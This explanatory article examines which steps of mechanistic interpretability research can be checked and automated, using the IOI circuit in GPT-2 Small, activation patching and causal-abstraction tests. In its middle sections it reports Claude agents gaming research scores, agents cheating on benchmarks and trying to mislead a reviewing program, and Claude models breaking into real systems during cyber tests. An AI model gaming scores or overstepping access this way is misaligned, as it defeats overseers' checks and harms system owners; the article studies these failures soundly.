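# Which parts of interpretability research can be checked and safely automated

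## What interpretability research consists of

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks represent, how they compute their outputs and why they behave as they do. It is needed because developers design a training procedure that sets a network's millions or billions of numerical parameters, instead of choosing them by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Mechanistic interpretability pursues this understanding by taking trained networks apart.

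People have done most of this work by hand, slowly, and on models much smaller than the ones companies deploy. Language models can now write code, run experiments and draft explanations, so they could do much of it instead. But they can also produce thousands of wrong explanations, which can read just as well as right ones. Researchers therefore need to know which steps they could automate without having to trust the results blindly. They have to assess each step separately, because some steps produce a number that anyone can recompute, while others produce a written explanation that somebody has to find convincing.

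### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Given some text, a transformer scores every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It first splits the text into tokens and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position.

From there on, every token position has its own running vector, and these vectors together form the *residual stream*. A layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule is:

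stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original input vectors plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this additive structure as central to interpretability research because it lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from separate components.

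An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each position, it computes three vectors called the query, key and value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to mix the values. The mixture then goes into the stream at the query's position. Researchers say a head "attends to" a word when the word's position gets a large weight. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value vectors and the head's output matrix determine what the head carries over.

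An *MLP layer* (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the vector's original length. The numbers in the longer list are the layer's neurons. Attention heads move most of the information between words, and MLP layers often transform what arrives or retrieve facts about it.

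After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a number, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Every number or vector the network computes on the way is an *activation*. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied ever since, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in all.

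### From a behavior to a circuit

Researchers divide the work into steps in different ways. Sharkey and colleagues give three steps that apply to reverse engineering an engine as much as a network: take the system apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reconstructed the procedure that several earlier teams had followed and gave more attention to the preparation. Together, the two accounts give a sequence of six subtasks: choosing a behavior, breaking the model's activations into parts, locating the parts that matter, testing them causally, describing them in words, and judging what the description implies about the model as a whole.

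To choose a behavior, researchers start with a trained model and something regular that someone has noticed it doing. They then develop a set of prompts that bring the behavior out and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. The best-known case is *indirect object identification* (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced for GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", because John is the one giving the drink. The team generated its prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

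Their main metric was the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other one:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means that the model favors Mary. Because probabilities are proportional to exponentiated logits, exponentiating the value gives the ratio of the two names' probabilities. At zero, the names are equally likely. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that some name comes next, cancels out, so the value measures only the model's preference between the two names.

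GPT-2 Small is tiny by present standards, but the IOI task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) picked it because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score; names, places and wording can be varied in a controlled way; and there is an existing literature to compare with. Those are good reasons, but they also make IOI unrepresentative. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the habit of studying easily defined tasks "streetlight interpretability" and warns that it gives a misleading picture of how hard an arbitrary task would be.

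Breaking activations into parts means using the model's architecture, or a large sample of its activations, to produce a graph whose nodes are the parts and whose edges are the flows of information between them. The simplest choice is to use the parts the designers built, which are the attention heads and MLP layers. At about that level of detail, GPT-2 Small already has some 32,000 edges, because each component can read what any earlier one has added to the residual stream. A finer graph can separate token positions or single neurons.

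Neurons are awkward units to study, though, because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. Superposition is still the main reason researchers use sparse dictionaries, which replace neurons with learned directions, called features, in the hope that each will represent one concept.

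To locate the parts that matter, researchers need the graph, the prompts, the metric and a second set of prompts that lack the information the behavior depends on. For IOI, the second set keeps the grammar but uses three different names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", so there is no single right answer. Researchers usually use activation patching, which means copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measuring the effect on the output. The result is a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that the researchers claim carry out the behavior.

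In practice, causal testing overlaps with locating, since both involve intervening on the model. But a causal test starts from a finished claim, for instance that these 26 heads account for most of the model's performance on the task. The researcher switches off everything outside the circuit, or something inside it, and measures how the metric changes. The researcher also has to choose how to switch off a component. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over the three-name sentences, because setting the output to zero had given noisy results.

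### The circuit published in 2022

That team, most of it at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, reported a circuit for IOI that became the field's standard example. Researchers have often tested later methods by checking whether they can find it again. The team's account begins with an algorithm that a person could follow: find all the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Three main groups of heads correspond to these steps.

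*Duplicate-token heads* work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream, which in effect marks the name as repeated. *S-inhibition heads* (the S is for subject) work at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", read the mark and write into the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". *Name-mover heads* also work at "to". They attend to the names earlier in the sentence and copy the name they attend to most into the output. Since they now attend less to "John", they copy "Mary", which raises its logit.

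Wang and colleagues found the groups in the reverse of this order, starting from the logits. To find the heads that affected the logits directly, they replaced each head's output with its output on a three-name sentence and checked whether the logit difference fell. This identified three name movers. They then looked for the heads that fed the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads, then looked for the heads that fed those, and so on back toward the input. They also separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Using prompts in which the two disagreed, they showed that the position signal had more effect.

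Four further groups bring the total to 26 heads. Previous-token heads and induction heads together perform the same function as the duplicate-token heads in another way. A previous-token head copies information about the first "John" onto the word after it, and an induction head at the second "John" uses that information to attend to that word. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. The team speculated that this hedging might help the model avoid large errors. They found the last group when, to their surprise, the circuit kept working after they knocked out all the name movers at once. They traced this to other heads that had taken over the role, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

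### Describing the parts and judging the whole

A circuit is only a list of components and connections. The description step takes the task, some prompts and that list as input and produces text. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the output is groups of components, each with a description of the function its members share. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), the output is a role for every component and a statement of what the circuit as a whole computes.

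"Name mover" is one such description. Wang and colleagues saw that these heads attend strongly to the correct name and guessed that they copy whatever they attend to. To test this, they took the stream at the position of a name and applied only the part of the head that determines what it carries over, as if the head attended only to that position. They then converted the result to logits. The name's logit was nearly always among the five highest, but seldom was for an average head.

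That experiment suits one hypothesis about one kind of head, and a different hypothesis would have needed a different experiment. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this stage less formulaic than the earlier ones. Researchers rely on intuition, design custom experiments, discard explanations and try again until they are satisfied. Papers usually present only the final explanation, so few failed guesses are published that a newcomer, or a program, might use to learn how the work proceeds.

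Judging what a description says about the model as a whole means using the results of all the earlier steps to make a claim that extends beyond the prompts studied. For IOI, the claim can be modest. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating *both* names should make it rank the wrong name higher more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model ranked the wrong name higher far more often, while a control passage that repeated only John's name had no such effect. They also acknowledged that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

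The larger hopes for the field rest on much broader claims. One is that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. Another is about a model's goals, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes as the internal mechanisms that determine its plans and actions. The paper expects that knowing these goals would help people predict the model's behavior across a broad range of situations. The IOI work makes no claim nearly this broad, and there is no metric like the logit difference for such claims.

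### Where the time went

Early on, searching for the circuit took much of the effort. *MechRL* (2026) points out that researchers choose the behavior and the graph once per study, whereas pruning the graph is an iterative search over tens of thousands of edges. Conmy and colleagues called pruning the time-consuming step in 2023 and wrote algorithms to automate it. They described relying on manual inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models, more behaviors, and behaviors that combine many smaller circuits.

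As programs got better at the search, describing what they found became the bottleneck. Khan and colleagues write that explaining components remains largely manual and hard to scale, and Haklay and colleagues note that past circuit analyses typically needed substantial time and several researchers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in 2025 that a person took a few hours to understand the circuits its own method finds, even for prompts of only tens of words. Current models reason over thousands of words, and sparse dictionaries can contain millions of features that each need a description.

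Lack of time also limits how well researchers check their own results. Wang and colleagues listed validations they had omitted for lack of time, including a direct check of whether the matrices of the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens. They also left the role of the MLP layers to future work, although the model could not do the task once they knocked out every MLP layer after the first. Automation looks most attractive for work like the duplicate-token check, where the team knew which experiment to run but had no time to run it.

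This is also why researchers have begun to build interpretability agents, language models that design and run such experiments over several steps. Barez and colleagues propose a division of labor in which programs extract candidate features and circuits, rank them, draft explanations and run consistency and causal checks. People take part in every stage, including validation. They set the scope, audit a sample of the explanations, investigate failures and decide what the findings imply.

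## What makes a subtask checkable, narrow and safe to automate

Whether a program should take over one of these subtasks depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. A subtask is *checkable* if testing its output takes less work than producing it, and a wrong answer would be unlikely to pass the test. Factoring a large number is checkable because finding the factors can take a computer years, but multiplying them together takes an instant, and no wrong pair gives the right product. A subtask is *narrow* if a person or program can do it without broad knowledge of the world. It is *safe* to automate if someone is likely to notice mistakes, if the program can't easily get a good score without doing the work, and if it does no damage while it runs.

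A subtask can be more or less checkable, narrow and safe to automate. Its checkability depends on the test, its narrowness on what the worker has to know, and its safety on what happens when the worker gets something wrong.

### Four kinds of check

A proof gives the most certainty. In interpretability, a proof can establish that a model's accuracy is at least some figure, and a program can verify it line by line, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. But it covers only the statement it proves, which can be very weak, such as that accuracy is at least zero, which is true of every model.

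Researchers can also compare a method's output with *ground truth*, an answer they know independently of the method, usually because they built it into the network themselves. But a network built for this purpose may be easier to interpret than one that learned its mechanisms in ordinary training. The published IOI circuit, often used to evaluate later methods, isn't ground truth in this sense, because Wang and colleagues found it with the same kinds of intervention that those methods use. Language models may also have learned the circuit already. In an example in Haklay and colleagues, a model asked what it knows about the circuit lists the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads by layer and number. An interpretability agent that reports those heads may therefore be recalling them rather than discovering them.

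A *computed score* comes from applying a formula to the model's behavior. One example is the share of the logit difference that remains after researchers switch off everything outside a circuit. Two people who run the same code on the same prompts should get the same number. This makes computed scores convenient for automation, since a program can generate thousands of candidates and keep those that score best.

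When no formula can score an answer, researchers rely on the *verdict* of a person or a model judge, which is a language model that grades answers. For example, a judge must decide whether "copies names" is a good description of an attention head. Averaging a thousand verdicts gives a number that looks like a computed score, but it is only as reliable as the judge.

### When the score is right and the explanation is wrong

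Rerunning the code shows whether the program calculated an explanation's score correctly, but not whether a high score means the explanation is right.

On the IOI task, a circuit can pass an easily checked test without fully explaining the model. A common check compares the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's, which Wang and colleagues put at 3.56. A hypothetical circuit that favored the right name by exactly 3.56 on every prompt would match that average perfectly, and anyone could confirm the arithmetic. But GPT-2 Small got only 79.7% of the prompts right in the run that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes. The hypothetical circuit would get the rest right too, so it could not be a full account of what the model does. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the published circuit also favors the wrong name on the prompts where the model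 does.

A score can reward leaving out real parts of the mechanism. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), negative name movers write in the opposite direction to the name movers. A program told to find the circuit with the largest logit difference would score higher by dropping the negative name movers, although the full model uses them.

Other conclusions depend on a chosen cutoff. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the IOI circuits of two versions of the model, one trained normally and one trained adversarially, on inputs altered to make it fail. If a circuit has to recover 85% of the model's behavior, the two versions need circuits of the same size. At stricter cutoffs, the standard version needs a much larger circuit. But a summary of the whole curve, which also counts fragments too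 small to reproduce the behavior, favors the standard version by 0.87 to 0.60. Even if all these numbers are correct, they don't show which version has the simpler mechanism. Faithfulness scores can also rank a worse circuit above a better one.

### Narrow subtasks that are hard to check, and the reverse

Searching for a circuit is narrow, because a program can switch heads off and record the results without knowing anything about stores or drinks. The claim that no smaller set of heads does as well as the reported circuit is just as narrow, but it is hard to check. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and therefore 2^144 possible sets of them, or about 2 × 10^43, which is too many to try. Someone who found a smaller set that did as well could refute the claim in minutes, but failing to find one proves little. Training a sparse dictionary raises a similar difficulty. It takes no knowledge of the world,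 and a program can measure exactly how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations, but a good reconstruction doesn't establish that the model uses the dictionary's features.

A subtask can also require broad knowledge and still be easy to check. For example, Wang and colleagues got GPT-2 Small to rank the wrong name higher by adding a sentence to the prompt. Writing such a sentence requires knowing English and having some idea of what people do in stores, but checking whether it works only requires running the model and comparing two logits.

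Even if a small, specialized program can do a subtask, its results may still be untrustworthy. But researchers can give a checkable subtask to a general model they don't trust, as long as a test catches its mistakes and the model can't do harm while working.

### What can go wrong

The most worrying failure is an error that nobody notices. One wrong label among a million features does little damage until somebody relies on it to decide that a model is harmless. Existing safety checks have already missed serious problems. Anthropic wrote, in its assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

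A program can also earn a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the teacher's performance and the strong model's potential. On math problems, one copy found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task, the strong model was supposed to judge whether programs worked, but Claude found that it could run them and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified both methods.

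A score can mislead even without cheating, because a method may exploit peculiarities of the models and data it was developed on. The best legitimate method recovered 97% of the gap on the chat data, compared with 23% for two researchers who had spent a week on the problem. It scored 94% on math but only 47% on coding, and Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

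Finally, an agent can do harm while it is still running experiments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluation environment had mistakenly given them internet access, and the testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards. An interpretability agent has less reason to attack anything, but it still needs to write and run code. Preventing this kind of harm requires limiting what the agent can access, because even a perfect check on its final output would come too late.

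### The case for rewarding useful interpretability

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, proposes a plan for automating all of interpretability research, based on checkability. The post defines interpretability as any method that looks inside a model and does better than methods that only observe its behavior. The plan assumes AI systems that can match research scientists on well-defined tasks lasting about a month, and it has three further premises.

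1. Good interpretability methods save time on other tasks. For example, a prompt may contain ten worked examples, and a researcher may want to know how much each one helps the model. Measuring this exactly means running the model on all 1,024 combinations of examples. Someone who understood the model's internals might predict the answer much faster.
2. Researchers can assemble such tasks now, before interpretability improves. Each task should be expensive to solve from behavior alone, cheap to verify, and of a kind that knowledge of the internals could speed up. The author expects about 25 tasks to be enough. Finding the correct answers by brute force may be expensive, but researchers only have to do it once, however many methods they test.
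3. Once the tasks provide a reward, AI systems can improve interpretability methods by trial and error. Interpretability then becomes an engineering problem like others on which progress has been predictable as computing power grows.

The reward works as follows. A research agent writes an interpretability method, which processes the model once and stores what it finds, such as circuits or a sparse dictionary. A second agent then attempts tasks that the research agent has never seen, once with the stored findings and once without. The reward on each task depends on two differences:

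performance gain = performance with the findings − performance without them

computation saved = computation without the findings − computation with them

The research agent's total reward is the average over the unseen tasks. A trick that works on only one task adds little to that average, so the agent has to find structure in the model that is useful for many tasks.

The author also insists that model judges must not supply the reward, because an agent that optimizes hard against a judge will eventually learn the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. This rules out training agents directly on some tasks that matter for safety. Researchers very much want to find situations in which a model behaves badly, for example, but recognizing bad behavior generally takes a judge. The plan is therefore to develop methods on verifiable tasks and hope that they carry over to tasks like this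 one. The author thinks these methods might help distinguish a model that underperforms on purpose from one that simply fails, since getting the best performance out of a model probably involves the same internal structures. The author is less hopeful about detecting a model that schemes toward a distant goal, because that goal could extend far beyond anything in the training tasks.

The author is unsure about these predictions. He or she gives a 5% chance of fully translating networks into terms people understand, and a 35% chance that new kinds of circuits and features will explain much of what a model does. The author also gives a 25% chance of ending up with task-specific tools that offer people no systematic insight, and a 15% chance that methods that ignore the internals altogether will prevail. The author estimates with 66% confidence that automation might arrive between 2027 and 2030.

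One reader objected that the stored findings might be useful to the second agent but meaningless to a person. The author agreed that the result might not be an interpretability method in the current sense. Another reader pointed out that a better score would have to come with better human understanding, and the reward doesn't guarantee this. That may not matter much if the aim is to predict what a model will do. But the plan doesn't automate describing a circuit in words, because it never tests whether anyone understands the description.

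### The case that important errors will go unnoticed

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), is about the kind of task that the plan leaves out. It distinguishes *crisp* tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from *fuzzy* ones, where the criteria are unclear. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. For example, people reliably recognize a picture of a bus, even though it's hard to define what makes it one. The problem is tasks that are both fuzzy and *hard to supervise*, meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

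They argue that safety research can't avoid such tasks. Nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or probes of a model's activations, and then have to judge how well the results predict what the model would do once deployed. They also have to combine many results into one estimate of risk. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe may be little stronger evidence than one if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. The overall estimate can then be badly wrong even though every paper reported its results accurately.

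People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make them harder to spot, mainly because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Copies of one model are also likely to share mistakes, and AI systems may make unfamiliar kinds. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

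The argument also applies to the hope that methods will carry over from verifiable tasks to tasks that are hard to verify. Suppose researchers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict a flawed measurement. To find out whether its skill carries over, researchers would have to judge the experiments it designs, which they couldn't do reliably in the first place. Breaking the task into smaller questions might help, though Bowkis and colleagues expect some of them to require difficult judgment too.

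This argument is serious but has limits. It is mostly a prediction, and the paper says that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. Companies also have commercial reasons to look for solutions, because they want AI to do other work that is hard to evaluate. Much of interpretability also allows second attempts. If someone publishes a wrong circuit for GPT-2 Small, other researchers can test it again later, and no one is hurt in the meantime. The argument is strongest when people use an explanation to decide whether to release a powerful model. It gives little reason to avoid automating circuit search, though Bowkis and colleagues warn that even tasks that seem clear-cut contain small judgment calls that affect the larger conclusion.

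### A test on measurable problems

If flawed human judgment is the danger, research with measurable outcomes should be safer to automate. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make this argument in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, and test automation on research of this kind. They studied post-training, the further training that shapes how a language model behaves, rather than interpretability, so their study bears only on the general principle.

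The study covered ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. Three to five benchmarks scored each method. On each benchmark, the agents tried to close as much as possible of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1:

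gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so it was zero if the model failed to improve on even one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate benchmark that they didn't know about tested whether the improvement was more general.

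Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Several benchmarks were essential because a score on just one, though accurate, was not a good guide to whether the model had become safer. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks the team hadn't optimized for, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and worsened the result on the other. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also produced average changes near zero on the others.

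For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison was unequal, because the researchers couldn't see their results and revise, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favors lucky results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human proposals closed 20% on average, but Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison and see it as a reason to let agents generate methods that people then refine.

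The benchmarks also relied more on judgment than the argument implies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in the blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The paper refers more cautiously to evaluations chosen in advance. Some of the benchmarks used language models to grade the answers, and so did Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behavior from another. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to nearly match the released model, but Petri supplied both the score that Sonnet 5 optimized and the evidence that it had succeeded. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* warns against this arrangement.

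The check for side effects was also loose. A method failed only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that random variation would produce a better score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the program that reviewed proposals; some transcripts fell into more than one group. Only one of these methods reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. The true number could be higher, since the monitor was another instance of Opus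 4.8 and relied partly on the agents' reasoning, where they tended to reveal their plans. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

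## Causal intervention tests

Researchers test claims about a model's mechanism by changing something inside the model and measuring how the output changes. Looking at activations isn't enough, because an attention head can carry information that no later component uses. The tests produce scores, but what a score proves depends on choices the researchers made before running the code.

### Activation patching

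*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as a method that takes three runs of the model. On an IOI pair, the runs are as follows.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a program saves its activations.
2. In the counterfactual run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is now "John". The program records the output.
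3. In the patched run, the model reads the counterfactual sentence again, but the program overwrites the output of one attention head with the output it saved from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

The program subtracts John's logit from Mary's in all three runs and calculates how far the patch moved the result back toward the clean run:

recovered share = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

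Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the counterfactual run and 1.0 in the patched run. The recovered share is then (1.0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.6. A share of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 would mean it fully restored the preference for "Mary". The program repeats the patched run for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and averages the results over many pairs.

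Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component's saved activation already reflects clean versions of everything in the layers before it. A late head's share can therefore include the effect of what earlier heads computed, so a share of 0.6 doesn't mean that the head itself produces 60% of the effect. To separate the head's own contribution from that of earlier heads, researchers use *path patching*, which lets a change reach only one chosen component instead of everything downstream.

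The direction of copying also matters. The example above is *denoising*, which tests whether clean activations are sufficient to restore the behavior. *Noising* copies counterfactual activations into the clean run and tests whether the clean ones were necessary. If a behavior needs two heads at once, denoising one of them doesn't restore it, but noising either one disrupts it. If either head is enough, denoising one restores the behavior, but noising one has no effect because the other head still produces it. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit resemble the second case, though backups usually compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so noising the original component would show only about 30% of its effect.

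Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. In the example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters both the right name and its place in the sentence, from second to first. If a researcher had instead used "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the right name would again change to "John" but would still come second. The test would then miss any component that tracks only position, and the researcher couldn't tell this from the scores. That would be a serious omission for IOI, where Wang and colleagues found that the position signal had more effect than the name signal.

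The choice of metric can also cause a test to miss components. When Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads on IOI sentences, they detected only one of the two negative name movers by measuring the probability of the right name, but detected both by measuring the logit difference.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation replaces a component's contribution with another value. Suppose a head writes 6 in some direction when the repeated name comes first and 4 when it comes second. *Zero ablation* replaces this value with 0, *mean ablation* replaces it with the average, 5, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the 4 or 6 that the head produced on another sentence.

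Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0 to test what happens when the head contributes nothing. But later components may depend on receiving roughly 5, whatever the sentence. As Wang and colleagues note, 0 is an arbitrary value, and the model may fail because it lost that constant rather than because it needed the head's information.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across that set. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over IOI sentences would preserve the information that some name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names to remove that information, and computed a separate average for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

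Resample ablation, which is the same operation as noising, replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input and tests whether the model can still do the task. Because the component produces the replacement value on a real input, resampling tends to put the model in less unfamiliar states than setting the activation to zero does. The new value can still be inconsistent with the other activations in the run.

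Instead of writing a second sentence, some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the important words. This is easy to automate, but Zhang and Nanda got different results with noise than with swapped names. With probability as the metric, swapping names detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise detected none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads. Noise also made one head look harmful, though according to Wang and colleagues it helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping names. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) still saw no consensus on best practice.

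### Testing a whole hypothesis

Patching an attention head can show that it affects the output without showing what it computes. To test a claim about the computation, researchers write the claim as an algorithm with intermediate variables. They then make matching interventions on the algorithm and the network, called *interchange interventions*, and check whether both respond the same way.

One hypothesis about IOI is that the model stores whether the correct name came first or second and uses this to choose its answer. To test it, a researcher takes a base sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct name is second. The source sentence is "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the correct name is first. The researcher runs the hypothesized algorithm on the base sentence but sets its position variable to "first", so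 it outputs "John". The researcher then runs the network on the base sentence, replacing the activations thought to hold the position with those from the source run. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should also answer "John". This is a demanding prediction, because "John" is the wrong answer to the base sentence and doesn't appear in the source sentence.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such trials in which the two agree:

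IIA = trials in which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all trials

The theory behind these tests is *causal abstraction*, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching intervention on the network. An *alignment* specifies which activations represent each of the algorithm's variables, and therefore which interventions match. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns part of the alignment. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so DAS uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activation space in which a few directions represent the variable. The researcher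 still has to supply the algorithm, the layer and the number of directions.

*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) uses an interpretability hypothesis to predict which activations a researcher can resample without changing the model's behavior. For example, if a head carries only the position of the repeated name, its output on one sentence should be interchangeable with its output on any other sentence where the repeated name has the same position. If a component is irrelevant, its output on any sentence should work as a replacement. A program makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits and checks whether the model's behavior stays the same. A vague hypothesis permits fewer replacements, so its test is easier to pass. Redwood Research used the method to refine its account of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks whether parentheses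 balance.

All of these tests need three things from a person before a program can run them:

| Test | Hypothesis | Inputs | Output metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Which components to try, and what difference they might carry | A clean and a counterfactual prompt | Usually the logit difference |
| Interchange intervention | An algorithm, and where or in what form the network may store its variables | Base and source inputs | Whether the network gives the algorithm's answer |
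| Causal scrubbing | What information each part carries, and which parts are irrelevant | A set of inputs to draw replacements from | How much of the model's performance survives |

Because each test has blind spots, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts a combination of results as strong evidence for a circuit: copying in the clean activations restores the behavior, removing the circuit ends it, a simpler substitute for the circuit still produces it, and the results hold on examples the researchers hadn't used before. This standard is sensible, but several results since 2023 show that a wrong or arbitrary explanation can pass some of these tests with high scores.

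### The patching illusion

Researchers can replace only the part of a component's output that lies along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the model's output as intended even if the model never uses that direction to do the task.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. From an input *x* it computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value contributes to the output. The first isn't used, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

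On the input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the third value from a run on the input 5 changes the output to 5, as expected. A researcher could instead patch along the diagonal between the first two values. The first value differs by 4 between the runs, and this patch splits the difference equally, adding 2 to each of the two values. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch looks just as successful, but it uses a pathway that is inactive in every normal run.

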